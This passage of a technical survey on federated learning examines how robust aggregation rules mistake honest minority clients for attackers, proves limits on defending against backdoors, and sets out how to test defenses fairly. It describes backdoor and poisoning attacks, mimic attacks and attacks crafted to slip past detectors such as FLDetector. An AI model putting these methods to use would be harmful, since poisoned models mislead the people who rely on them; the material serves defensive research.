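With three classes, all honest gradients lie in a triangle, and the gradient of a client that holds only one class is at a corner. *BOBA* (2022), a paper on aggregation when label shares differ, extends this shape to any number of classes, with one corner per class. Real gradients lie near the shape rather than exactly in it, because each client has only a sample of examples.

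In the earlier example of ten hospitals, the nine general hospitals would cluster at one spot, and the cancer centre would sit alone near the melanoma corner. It can't move closer to the others without misrepresenting its data. An attacker is free to choose an update between the cluster and the corner, closer to the majority than the honest cancer centre is.

### The seven clients with one honest outlier

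Suppose H5 now sends (0.2, 1.0) instead of (1.0, 0.1), and the other six updates stay the same. H5 is still honest, but it holds classes that the other clients rarely see, and learning them requires a large increase in the second parameter, which the backdoor also uses. An ideal rule should now return the new average of the five honest updates, which has moved from (1.00, 0.04) to (0.84, 0.22).

With $f = 2$, the Krum scores become:

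| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 | X1 | X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum score | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.43 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

H5 has by far the worst score because even its nearest neighbours, the two attackers, are far from it. Krum selects H1, so the model learns nothing from H5. Multi-Krum, set to keep five updates, drops H5 and X2 and keeps X1. Changing the cut-off would not help, because any cut-off that keeps H5 also keeps both attackers.

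The trimmed mean makes a similar mistake one parameter at a time. The sorted values for the second parameter are −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. Trimming two values from each end discards H5's 1.0 and leaves X1's 0.5 in the average.

With the reference (1, 0), FLTrust gives H5 about 3% of the total weight and the attackers 28%. A better root dataset would help only a little. Even if the reference pointed exactly along the honest average, H5 would get 7% and the attackers 30%, because the attackers' updates are closer in direction to that average than H5's is.

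In FLAME, H1 to H4 form an idealised cluster that excludes H5 along with the attackers. Four of seven clients is the smallest possible majority, so if one more honest client had unusual data, any majority cluster would have to include an outlier, honest or malicious.

Norm clipping barely changes any update. H5's length is 1.02 and the median is 1.00, so the server shortens H5's update by only 2%, and it leaves X1 and X2 as they are.

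| Rule | Result | H5 | X1 and X2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the honest clients only | (0.84, 0.22) | Included | Excluded |
| Plain mean | (0.83, 0.31) | Included | Included |
| Krum, $f = 2$ | (1.00, 0.00) | Lost | Excluded |
| Multi-Krum, keeping five | (0.96, 0.12) | Lost | X1 included |
| Trimmed mean, $k = 2$ | (0.90, 0.23) | Lost | Partly included |
| Median | (0.90, 0.10) | Lost | Excluded |
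| Clipping at the median length | (0.81, 0.31) | Included | Included |
| FLTrust, reference (1, 0) | (0.92, 0.21) | 3% of the weight | 28% of the weight |
| FLAME, before noise | (0.97, 0.02) | Lost | Excluded |

A rule can therefore fail by admitting attackers, as clipping does here, or by losing the minority client, as Krum, the median and FLAME do. Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust do both. *BOBA* likewise distinguishes selection bias against some honest clients from greater vulnerability to attack. Measuring only the attack success rate would miss the harm to H5.

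### Failure without any attacker

An aggregation rule can ignore honest clients even when nobody attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which 11 clients send −1 and 10 send +1. The average is about −0.05, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return −1. These rules are designed to return a representative client's update, but no single update in this example represents both groups.

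Karimireddy and colleagues then trained a classifier of handwritten digits with no malicious clients. They made the most common digit 500 times as frequent as the rarest. In one version they gave each client a random sample of the data, and in the other they sorted the data by digit and gave each client a slice.

| Rule | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, sorted by digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% |
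| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |

The models failed more badly than an accuracy of 80% or 90% suggests. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, they had learned only the two or three most common digits. Each digit was about half as common as the one before, so the top three made up almost 90% of the data.

Larger batches of training examples reduce the differences between honest updates only when those differences come from random sampling, since each update then becomes a better estimate of the same gradient. If one client has only fours and another only nines, larger batches estimate each client's gradient more precisely, but the two gradients still differ.

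Attackers can exploit this weakness without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, every malicious client copies the same honest client's update. If X1 and X2 both copied H4 in the example, H4's Krum score would fall from 0.11 to 0.01, and Krum would select H4's update. The server cannot filter out the copies by their content, because they are identical to an honest update.

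One test used 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, and data in which every digit was equally common. When the data were sorted by digit, the mimic attack reduced accuracy to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, while plain averaging kept 93%. When the data were IID, all three stayed above 90%. The attack plants no backdoor, but the results show that a robust rule can reduce accuracy more than the attackers could under plain averaging.

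### Why some error is unavoidable

The problem is not limited to these particular rules. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no training algorithm can avoid some error when honest clients differ and some clients may be malicious. Let $L_i(w)$ be client $i$'s average loss on its own data, $H$ the set of honest clients, and $L(w)$ the average of their losses. Their measure of difference is a number $\zeta^2$ such that, for every $w$,

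$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L(w)\|^2 \leq \zeta^2$$

This bounds the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean. In the seven-client example, moving H5 alone raises that average from about 0.01 to 0.26.

For any algorithm, there are honest clients within this bound for which the final model $\hat w$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\hat w)\|^2 \geq \Omega\!\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2\right)$$

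The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The gradient is zero at the best model for the honest clients, so the left side measures how far training ends from that point. The unavoidable error grows with both the malicious share and the difference between honest clients, and longer training doesn't remove it.

The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. Nine have a loss that is lowest at 0, and the tenth has an equally curved loss that is lowest at 1. If the tenth client is honest, the best shared value is 0.1. If it is malicious and pretends to have such data, the best value for the nine honest clients is 0. The server receives the same updates either way, so it ends at the same value, which must be at least 0.05 away from the right answer in one of the cases. If the tenth client's loss were lowest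 at 10, the unavoidable error would be 0.5.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a related construction in which two problems have different solutions but a robust rule returns the same result for both.

There is an exception when one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly. All the honest gradients are then zero at that model, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can reach it if the malicious share is small enough. Very large neural networks may come close to this condition. As training proceeds, the honest gradients shrink together and an attempt to disrupt training stands out more. This helps less against backdoors, because a model that can fit every honest client's data may also be able to fit the attacker's. Wang and colleagues expect high-capacity models to be easier to backdoor for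 this reason.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which no algorithm can guarantee anything. It is usually given as one half, but *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that it falls when honest clients' data differ.

They begin by replacing $\zeta^2$, because for some ordinary problems no finite value exists. In least-squares regression, for example, the honest gradients can move further and further apart as the model moves away from the solution. Their condition lets the difference grow with the average gradient:

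$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L(w)\|^2 \leq G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

$G$ measures the disagreement between clients' gradients that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ measures how quickly that disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, describe $G$ as the gap between the clients' best models and the shared one, and $B$ as a difference in scale between the clients' gradients.

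For smooth, strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \varepsilon \geq \frac{G^2}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2)f}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With $B = 0$ the breakdown point is the usual one half. It is one third for $B = 1$ and one sixth for $B = 2$. The error also rises before that point. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, the last fraction is 0.125 for $B = 0$ and 0.25 for $B = 2$.

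A minority of attackers can be enough because a majority of clients may have little influence on the result. In the proof, $f$ clients pull strongly towards one solution, another $f$ pull equally strongly towards a different one, and the rest have nearly flat losses, so they have little effect. Either group of $f$ could be the malicious one. The flatter the remaining clients' losses, the further apart the two solutions can be, and beyond the breakdown point they can be arbitrarily far apart.

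Allouah and colleagues also saw a lower breakdown point in practice. When each client held data for only one digit, four robust rules stopped converging once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

These limits are worst cases over all problems that satisfy the condition, so training on a particular dataset may still succeed above the breakdown point. A server operator also can't look up the breakdown point for a system, because $G$ and $B$ depend on the honest clients' gradients at every possible model. Allouah and colleagues could only approximate them for their own experiment.

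How close a given rule comes to the limit depends on its robustness coefficient $\kappa$. This is a number such that the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is never more than $\kappa$ times the honest updates' average squared distance from their mean. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. Training with a rule of coefficient $\kappa$ leaves a squared gradient of at most

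$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}$$

provided that $\kappa B^2 < 1$. Putting the smallest possible $\kappa$ into that condition gives $f/n < 1/(2 + B^2)$ again, so the two results match.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists coefficients that researchers have proved for common rules. With no attackers ($f = 0$), the trimmed mean's coefficient is 0, because it trims nothing and becomes the plain average. Krum's is 6 and the geometric median's is 4, so their guarantees allow an error several times as large as the honest spread. This fits the failures of Krum and the geometric median without attackers. Krum's coefficient also means that its guarantee needs $B^2$ below one sixth, which only very similar clients would satisfy.

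Ruan and colleagues also account for the random noise that arises when clients compute gradients on small batches. This noise adds its own error, which clients can remove by sending a running average of their recent gradients, called momentum. The error from $G$ remains, and they prove that it must. Their analysis covers rules that use only the clients' updates, so it excludes methods such as FLTrust.

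### What a small error can hide

All these theorems concern the honest clients' overall loss, not how often a backdoor works. Karimireddy and colleagues say they focus on overall accuracy, not any subproblem. Ranking rules by overall loss and by backdoor success can give opposite orders. In the example with the unusual H5, the trimmed mean comes closest to the honest average, at a squared distance of 0.004, although it uses X1's value for the backdoor parameter. Krum and FLAME exclude both attackers but are farthest away, at 0.07 and 0.06, compared with 0.009 for the plain mean.

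*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for malicious clients that mislabel their data but otherwise follow the training procedure, such as email users who mark spam as legitimate. False labels can change a client's gradient by only a limited amount. If honest clients already differ enough, plain averaging has a smaller learning error than the robust rules, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. This is a good reason not to apply a robust rule automatically when the concern is overall accuracy, but it does not justify relying on plain averaging against backdoors, because the proof bounds the learning error and not the attack's success.

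Wang and colleagues show how little a backdoor may need to change. They look for a change to one layer's weights that leaves every ordinary input alone but gives chosen rare inputs the attacker's label. If $x$ is the layer's input for a given example, the change $D$ must satisfy $Dx = 0$ for every ordinary example and produce the required shift for every rare one. These are linear equations, and under the theorem's conditions the smallest solution satisfies

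$$\|D\| \leq \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{R}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of rare inputs, $\varepsilon$ now stands for the size of an input disturbance that would already fool the model, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is larger when the layer separates the inputs more clearly. So if small disturbances can fool a model, a small change in its weights is enough to give it a backdoor.

The backdoored model gives exactly the same outputs on the ordinary examples, so if honest clients hold only those, their loss does not change. Even a proof that training reaches the lowest possible honest loss would then not rule out a backdoor. The theorem requires the layer to be at least as wide as the number of examples, which is a demanding condition. It shows that a low honest loss and a backdoor can coexist, but not that every real network can contain a backdoor that leaves the honest loss unchanged.

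### Why updates alone cannot settle the question

The two-situation argument behind the error bounds also applies to backdoors. Suppose one hospital in a consortium sees a rare kind of skin lesion and labels it harmless. If the label is right, the hospital has knowledge that no other client can supply. If it is wrong, the model will learn to dismiss a cancer. The argument that the server cannot tell these cases apart has five steps:

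1. The server decides from the updates alone and never sees the clients' examples.
2. Nothing the server knows rules out an honest client with rare inputs that carry this label and that no other client holds.
3. A malicious client can train on the same inputs with the same label when the label is wrong, and can otherwise follow the procedure exactly.
4. The server then receives the same updates in both cases, so it produces the same model.
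5. If the model learns the label, the attack succeeds in the malicious case. If it does not, the model loses the honest client's knowledge in the honest case.

Collecting updates over more rounds doesn't help, because the malicious client can keep training as the honest one would. More generally, Gaucher and colleagues note that malicious clients cannot be told apart from honest clients with outlying losses.

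Even if the server could see the examples in step 1, it might not be able to detect a backdoor. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that full access to the training data is not enough without assumptions about what normal data look like. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". A model trained on the unmodified collection can behave in the same way, answering "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to a photograph.

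Inspecting the finished model isn't a general solution either. Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether a network agrees everywhere with a known correct labelling is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. They also construct backdoors in regions so small that a gradient-based search is very unlikely to find them. These are worst-case results and don't rule out finding cruder triggers.

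Step 3 limits the attacker. To stay indistinguishable from an honest client, the attacker must send an update of ordinary size, which averaging dilutes, and must not change it in ways that honest training would not. Clipping enforces the size limit without identifying anyone.

Step 2 is the easiest to break, because it fails as soon as the server has independent evidence about the rare inputs, which other clients may supply. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the attacker's rare inputs with the correct labels, the attack became weaker on all five of their tasks. It was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these inputs. The argument applies fully only to data that a single client holds.

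A root dataset at the server helps if it includes correctly labelled examples of the disputed inputs. A hundred examples of common rashes would not show whether the rare lesion is harmless. The consortium could instead ask a second specialist to examine the hospital's cases, or rely on what it knows about the hospital. Neither check is practical for millions of anonymous phones.

Without such evidence, a defense has to assume something about attackers or honest data. Khaddaj and colleagues find that existing defenses assume, for example, that poisoned examples look different inside the network, that the trigger is small, or that common features are enough for good accuracy. An attacker can violate the first two assumptions, and honest minority clients violate the third because their rare examples matter for accuracy.

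Estimates of clients' label shares have a similar limitation. In *BoBa*, a defense unrelated to the similarly named *BOBA*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out that an outlier may result from unusual data, an attack or both. They infer each client's label shares from its update and compare the client with others that have similar shares. This can clear a cancer centre of suspicion if the consortium contains several. But the inferred shares add no evidence beyond the updates, so they cannot show whether the only hospital with a rare lesion has labelled it correctly.

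## Setting up a fair test

Whether a rule confuses minority clients with attackers depends on how the honest clients differ and on what the attackers do, so a test result applies only to the data and attack used in the test. Nearly all tests are simulations, in which the tester divides a dataset among simulated clients and makes some of them malicious. Because the tester knows which clients are malicious, they can count the defense's mistakes exactly.

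A test has four steps: split the data, design the attack, train the model without an attack, and then measure the attack's effect. Researchers make different choices at each step, and some of these largely decide the result. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defenses and found six recurring pitfalls. While building *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues found inconsistent settings and programming errors in published attacks.

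### Step one: split the data

Testers usually divide an image dataset among clients with a Dirichlet split, written Dir(α). For each client, the tester draws one random value per class from a gamma distribution with shape α, then divides the values by their sum to get each class's share of the client's data. When α is small, most of the values are close to zero and a few are much larger, so one or two classes make up most of the client's data.

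The table shows a typical client with 500 examples from a ten-class dataset. The counts for the two Dirichlet splits come from evenly spaced percentiles of the gamma distribution (5th, 15th, ..., 95th) instead of random draws.

| Split | Examples per class, most common class first | Chance that two of a client's examples share a label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IID | 50 of each | 10% |
| Dir(0.5) | 205, 110, 71, 47, 30, 19, 11, 5, 2, 0 | 25% |
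| Dir(0.1) | 382, 89, 23, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 55% |

At α = 0.5 this client has examples of nine classes. At α = 0.1, three classes make up almost 99% of its data. The last column is an average over all clients, which for $K$ classes equals

$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{K\alpha + 1}$$

Dao and colleagues found α = 0.2 in the paper on the defense BackdoorIndicator, 0.5 in the paper on the attack IBA and 0.9 in the paper on the attack A3FL. With ten classes, the formula gives 40%, 25% and 19%, so the clients in the A3FL tests were much closer to IID than those in the BackdoorIndicator tests.

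Two programs can also implement Dir(α) differently. The version above draws label shares for each client and can give every client the same amount of data. Another version draws, for each class, the share that goes to each client, so clients also get different amounts of data. In Khan and colleagues' Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, dataset sizes varied widely. At α = 0.5 clients held about seven to ten classes, while at α = 0.1 some held only about two.

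A Dirichlet split represents minority clients poorly. It treats all classes alike, so with 100 clients and ten classes, each class will be the most common one at about ten clients. Many clients will have unusual data, but most will share their main class with several others. To reproduce the cancer centre among nine general hospitals, the tester has to create such a client deliberately, for example by giving one class to a single client.

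The other common splits produce different kinds of variation:

- With a fixed number of classes per client, the tester sorts the examples by label and deals each client a few blocks, often two. This is an extreme split, because a client has no examples at all of most classes.
- With a group split, the tester forms one group of clients per class and gives each group extra examples of its class. Clients in the same group have IID data, so every honest client has others like it. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on this kind of split.
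- With added noise, the tester disturbs each client's inputs by a different amount. The labels stay balanced and only the features differ.
- With unequal quantities, some clients hold far more data than others. They take more training steps in each pass, so their updates tend to be longer and norm clipping affects them more.
- With a natural split, each client is a real person. FEMNIST groups handwritten characters by writer and has about 3,500 clients. The Reddit dataset in *BackFed* groups comments by user and has 83,293.

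The choice between a group split and a Dirichlet split can change how well a defense appears to work. Khan and colleagues used the trimmed mean to train a classifier of clothing photographs. Without an attack, accuracy was 84% with the most uneven group split and 86% with Dir(0.1). Under the same untargeted attack, it fell to 75% with the group split and 59% with Dir(0.1). They attribute the gap to the wider spread of honest updates in the Dirichlet split, which makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

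Natural splits are the most realistic because their clients differ in several ways at once, as real clients do, but a tester can't adjust how much the clients differ. A good test therefore uses both a natural split and a Dirichlet split, with at least two values of α for the Dirichlet split to show how well the defense works as the differences grow.

### Step two: design the attack

The share of malicious clients can refer to the whole population or to one round. *BackFed* makes 10 of 100 clients malicious, and the server picks ten clients at random in each round. On average one of them is malicious, but about a third of rounds have none. In 300 rounds, two or three will probably have four or more malicious clients, more than Krum can tolerate among ten updates.

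Some tests control when malicious clients take part. Dao and colleagues found three patterns in published work. In single-shot attacks, a malicious client takes part in only one round and enlarges its update. In fixed-frequency attacks, the simulation selects a malicious client at regular intervals. In multi-shot attacks, it selects all the malicious clients in every round for a certain period. *BackFed* mainly uses a variant of multi-shot attacks in which malicious clients act whenever the server happens to pick them. A rule can do well under one pattern and badly under another, so a test should include both single-shot and multi-shot attacks.

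Forcing malicious clients to participate together can make an attack look much stronger. In a distributed-trigger attack, each malicious client trains on only one fragment of the trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. The original study had all the attackers take part together and found this attack more effective than one with a single fixed trigger. When participation was random, Dao and colleagues found the fixed trigger more effective. Against plain averaging on CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was 58.2%, compared with 37.8% for the distributed trigger. When they restored the original conditions, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer.

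The tester also needs to state the share of poisoned data. In *BackFed*'s image tests, malicious clients poison 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch, and in its text tests they poison all of them. A larger share plants the backdoor faster but makes the update look less like an honest one. If the server weights clients by dataset size, the tester must also limit how much data a malicious client may claim. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest at most 100 times the average honest client's amount.

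Testers must also choose whether malicious clients share a dataset, which most studies ignore. If they do, their updates point in similar directions and reinforce one another. If they have separate datasets, their updates point in different directions and honest training erases the backdoor more easily. Dao and colleagues found that the effectiveness of Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to make backdoors last, depends on this choice. Separate datasets are more realistic when the attacker has taken over real devices, while a shared dataset suits an attacker who created the clients.

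Triggers fall into four broad types:

| Trigger | How it works | What to watch for in a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | The same pattern every time | Easy to reproduce, but honest training tends to erase it |
| Distributed | Each malicious client trains on a fragment | Depends on attackers taking part together |
| Edge-case | Rare inputs that honest clients seldom hold | Usually lasts longer, but results depend on the dataset |
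| Optimised | Computed against the current model | Can fool a model that has no backdoor |

For attacks with optimised triggers, such as IBA and A3FL, a tester should also record the ASR before poisoning starts. Dao and colleagues observed an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client had poisoned the model, because the trigger exploited features the model had already learned from honest data. No aggregation rule can prevent this part of the attack by rejecting malicious updates. Results may also differ between datasets. On CIFAR-10, optimised triggers reached an ASR of up to 100%, but on FEMNIST's small greyscale images they peaked at around 80% and then fell to 60%.

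A fair test should also include an attack designed against the defense. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. Khan and colleagues found that it separated malicious from honest clients perfectly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They then designed an attack whose updates stay close to the predicted ones. Under this attack, FLDetector missed every malicious client in the tests with FedAvg on MNIST, where 5% to 20% of clients were malicious.

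Malicious clients should face the same deadline as honest ones. IBA's clients keep training their trigger until it works well enough locally, which could take longer than a real server would wait. In a later summary of *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues report that most backdoor attacks need so much training time that a server could hinder them with a time limit.

### How many malicious clients are realistic

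In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues object to the large shares of malicious clients in most studies and propose realistic ones. For systems with thousands to billions of devices, they suggest at most 0.1% if the attacker can only poison data, and 0.01% if the attacker controls the updates directly. Earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed 20% to 50%.

Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break their security protections, rent an existing network of hijacked devices, or build a new one. The devices then have to escape anti-malware checks, and skilled engineers have to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's developer might reach a share above 10%, but would probably also control the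 server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

At realistic shares of malicious clients, most rounds include no attacker. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.1% of the population is malicious, it will pick a malicious client about once every 20 rounds. At 0.01%, it will pick one about once every 200 rounds.

One reply is that attackers don't need to take over real devices. *MPAF* (2022) argues that creating fake clients is much cheaper than compromising genuine ones, and *DarkFed* (2024) extends this to backdoors by training fake clients on unrelated data. Shejwalkar and colleagues anticipated this objection, saying that a company whose service admits millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning.

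*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes this as a difference between systems. It associates compromised clients with shares below 1% and with well-protected products such as Google's keyboard and Siri. Fake clients are associated with shares above 10% and with less secure platforms, where an attacker can run many simulated phones on one computer. The paper also describes an intermediate attacker, who compromises a few real devices and uses their data to make many fake clients more convincing. *XFED* (2026) says attacks typically need a share of about 20% and acknowledges that fake clients are less viable where the server verifies participants.

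For backdoors, the stronger objection is that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor worked about half the time with only eight malicious clients out of about 80,000. That is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic for such an attacker. Backdoors can therefore do harm even when the malicious share is small, although such small shares are a good reason to doubt a defense tested only at 20% or more.

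The share of malicious clients should match the system under test. For a phone app with verified users, a tester could use 0.01% and 0.1%, and add 10% as a stress test. For a consortium of ten hospitals, the test would start at 10%, or one malicious hospital.

### Step three: train a baseline and warm up the defense

A fair test needs at least four runs: plain averaging and the defense, each with and without the attack. The runs without the attack show how much the defense lowers ordinary accuracy, and the runs with it show how much protection the defense adds. Without the run that attacks plain averaging, a failed attack can look like a successful defense. On FEMNIST, *BackFed*'s distributed trigger had an attack success rate of only 0.2% against plain averaging, so a similar rate against a robust rule is not evidence that the rule works.

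The runs should differ only in the aggregation rule and the presence of the attack. They need the same model, local training and client weights. The server's learning rate also matters. Dao and colleagues found that a higher rate lets a backdoor take hold faster but also helps honest updates erase it faster once the attack stops. They recommend 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise but use 0.1 for the defenses that have a server learning rate, so backdoors may last longer in their comparison than they would at the recommended setting.

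Dao and colleagues start attacks only after the model has converged. For CIFAR-10, they first train it for 2,000 rounds with plain averaging, reaching 74% accuracy. The model then trains under the defense for 300 warm-up rounds without an attack. The attack runs for the next 300 rounds, and training continues for another 300 after it ends.

The warm-up separates the effects of the attack from the effects of changing the aggregation rule. Norm clipping, for example, changes how far the model moves in each round, and therefore the honest updates in later rounds. A tester who introduces clipping and the attack together can't tell which of them caused a change. This schedule does not cover attackers who are present from the start of training, so a server operator who expects them should add a separate test.

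### Step four: measure the results

ASR changes from round to round, and an average over the whole attack understates a backdoor that takes time to develop. *BackFed* reports three numbers instead:

- The average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack shows where it settles.
- The highest ASR in any round shows the worst model that the server could have deployed.
- The lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack stops for which the ASR stays above 50%.

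The average, highest value and lifespan can lead to different conclusions about a defense. With the robust learning rate (RLR) and a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the average was 11.3% but the highest value was 100%. With median aggregation, the average was 59.5%, almost the same as the 58.2% under plain averaging, but the backdoor lasted 6 rounds instead of 263. Dao and colleagues stop tracking the backdoor after 300 rounds, so their maximum lifespan of 299 means that it lasted at least that long.

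When calculating the attack success rate (ASR), the tester should exclude images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because classifying them correctly would count as a success even if the attack had failed.

Measuring a defense's effect on accuracy requires a separate run without attackers, since the attack itself might lower accuracy. *BackFed* trains the model for this run from scratch under the defense, so the result includes any harm the defense does early in training.

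Tests of a filtering rule should also report its false positive rate in rounds without attackers, which may be most rounds in a real system. The tester must not give the rule the number of attackers. *BackFed* gives Multi-Krum the true number in every round. In a round without attackers, Multi-Krum then rejects no updates, so its false positive rate is always zero. Its precision and recall are also always equal, because it rejects exactly as many updates as there are malicious ones. These numbers measure how well Multi-Krum ranks the updates, but not how it would perform on a server that has to estimate the number of attackers.

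The tester should also report results per client and per class, since good overall accuracy can hide harm to minority clients. Each run should be repeated with different random splits and different malicious clients, and the report should include the spread of the results.

### What went wrong in published tests

Khan and colleagues' six pitfalls, with their estimates of how common each is among the 50 papers, are as follows.

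| Pitfall | How common | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets that are easy to defend | About 30% use only MNIST | Use harder tasks, including language |
| IID data | About 50% | Use natural or strongly uneven splits |
| Slow training algorithms | About 40% | Use FedAvg or something faster |
| Only small systems | Only 24% test the setting with many devices | Test at large scale and count the costs |
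| Simple attacks | About 40% | Use strong attacks and one aimed at the defense |
| Only overall accuracy | Only 4% report results per client | Report per client and per class |

Two of these percentages do not match the table of papers in their appendix, which lists seven papers that use only MNIST (14%) and one with per-client results (2%). The other figures roughly match the table.

Their experiments show how the choice of dataset and training algorithm can distort a test. With 20% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10, so a test on MNIST alone would have made the defense look successful. Slow training, by contrast, exaggerates the attack. With FedSGD, in which each client sends a single gradient per round, an attack lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. With FedAvg, which needed only 50 rounds, the same attack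 lowered it from 98% to 96%.

All these experiments used untargeted attacks, so they do not show how much each pitfall distorts a backdoor test. Of the 50 papers in the appendix table, 15 tested a backdoor attack, and only two of those used IID data alone. Ignoring non-IID data is therefore less common in the backdoor papers than in the full set, where the figure is 50%, though 15 papers is a small sample.

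Dao and colleagues found errors in the code behind several attacks:

- Most attacks insert the trigger after the program has already preprocessed the image. In real use, the trigger has to be in the original image, before preprocessing.
- A3FL's program allows input values between −2 and 2, although valid ones lie between 0 and 1. The attack became much weaker when Dao and colleagues corrected this.
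- 3DFed, an attack designed to avoid detection, was tested against a faulty copy of a defense called DeepSight. The copy miscalculated the distances between clusters and so missed malicious updates.
- Neurotoxin's program uses the same data to train the backdoor and to test it.

Dao and colleagues write that such bugs "artificially inflate" the attacks' reported performance, so some defenses may be better than the attack papers imply. But optimised triggers can still succeed after the corrections. In *BackFed*, which presumably uses the corrected code, A3FL's mean ASR was 96.9% against plain averaging on CIFAR-10.

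### A checklist for reviewers

1. Does the paper name the split and its settings, and say whether clients hold equal amounts of data?
2. Does it use a natural split or several values of α, and include an honest client whose data no other client has?
3. Does the malicious share fit the system that the defense is for?
4. Does the server pick malicious clients at random, or does the simulation force them in?
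5. Does the paper say how much data each malicious client poisons and whether the attackers share a dataset?
6. Do malicious clients meet the same deadlines as honest ones?
7. Do the attacks include single-shot and multi-shot versions, an optimised trigger, and one attack aimed at this defense?
8. Does each attack succeed against plain averaging under the same settings, and what is its ASR before poisoning starts?
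9. Did the model train under the defense for a while before the attack began?
10. Does the paper give the average and highest ASR, the backdoor's lifespan, and the accuracy without attackers?
11. What is the false positive rate in attack-free rounds when the defense does not know the number of attackers?
12. Does the paper report results per client and per class, over several random splits?
13. Does the code insert triggers into original inputs, keep their values valid, and separate training data from test data?
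14. If the authors rewrote someone else's attack or defense, did they first reproduce its published results?

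## Choosing the parameters of each rule

A rule's test result also depends on the parameters the tester chooses. Krum needs an assumed number of attackers, norm clipping needs a limit on the length of each update, and RLR needs a vote threshold. Testers often choose these values using information that a real server lacks. In the FLTrust experiments, for example, Cao and colleagues gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients, which they acknowledge favours both rules.

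### How many attackers to expect in a round

A server that knew the malicious share of the population would still not know how many attackers it had picked in a given round. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, and 10 sampled per round, the chance of picking exactly $j$ attackers is

$$P(j) = \binom{10}{j}\binom{90}{10-j} \Big/ \binom{100}{10}$$

A round has a 33% chance of including no attacker, 41% of one, 20% of two and 6% of three or more. A server that prepares for the average of one attacker per round will therefore face more than one in about a quarter of rounds.

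Suppose a filtering rule always drops $f$ updates and drops every attacker's update before any honest one. With $f = 2$, it drops two honest updates when a round has no attacker and one when it has one attacker. These cases have probabilities 0.33 and 0.41, so the rule drops 2 × 0.33 + 0.41 = 1.07 honest updates per round on average.

| Updates always dropped ($f$) | Rounds in 300 with more than $f$ attackers | Honest updates dropped per round |
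| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 18 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 2.01 |

When clients' data differ, these losses fall more heavily on some honest clients than on others. Each client takes part in about 30 of the 300 rounds. Suppose $f = 2$ and the rule always ranks attackers as more unusual than honest clients. If one honest client's update is always the most unusual of the honest ones, the rule drops it whenever the round has fewer than two attackers, which is about 23 of its 30 rounds. A real rule ranks clients less accurately, so it drops more honest updates and lets some attackers through.

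Larger rounds make the choice easier. If the server samples 100 clients from 1,000, again with 10% malicious, dropping 16% of the updates covers every attacker in roughly 98% of rounds. With ten clients per round, dropping 20% does so in only 94% of rounds.

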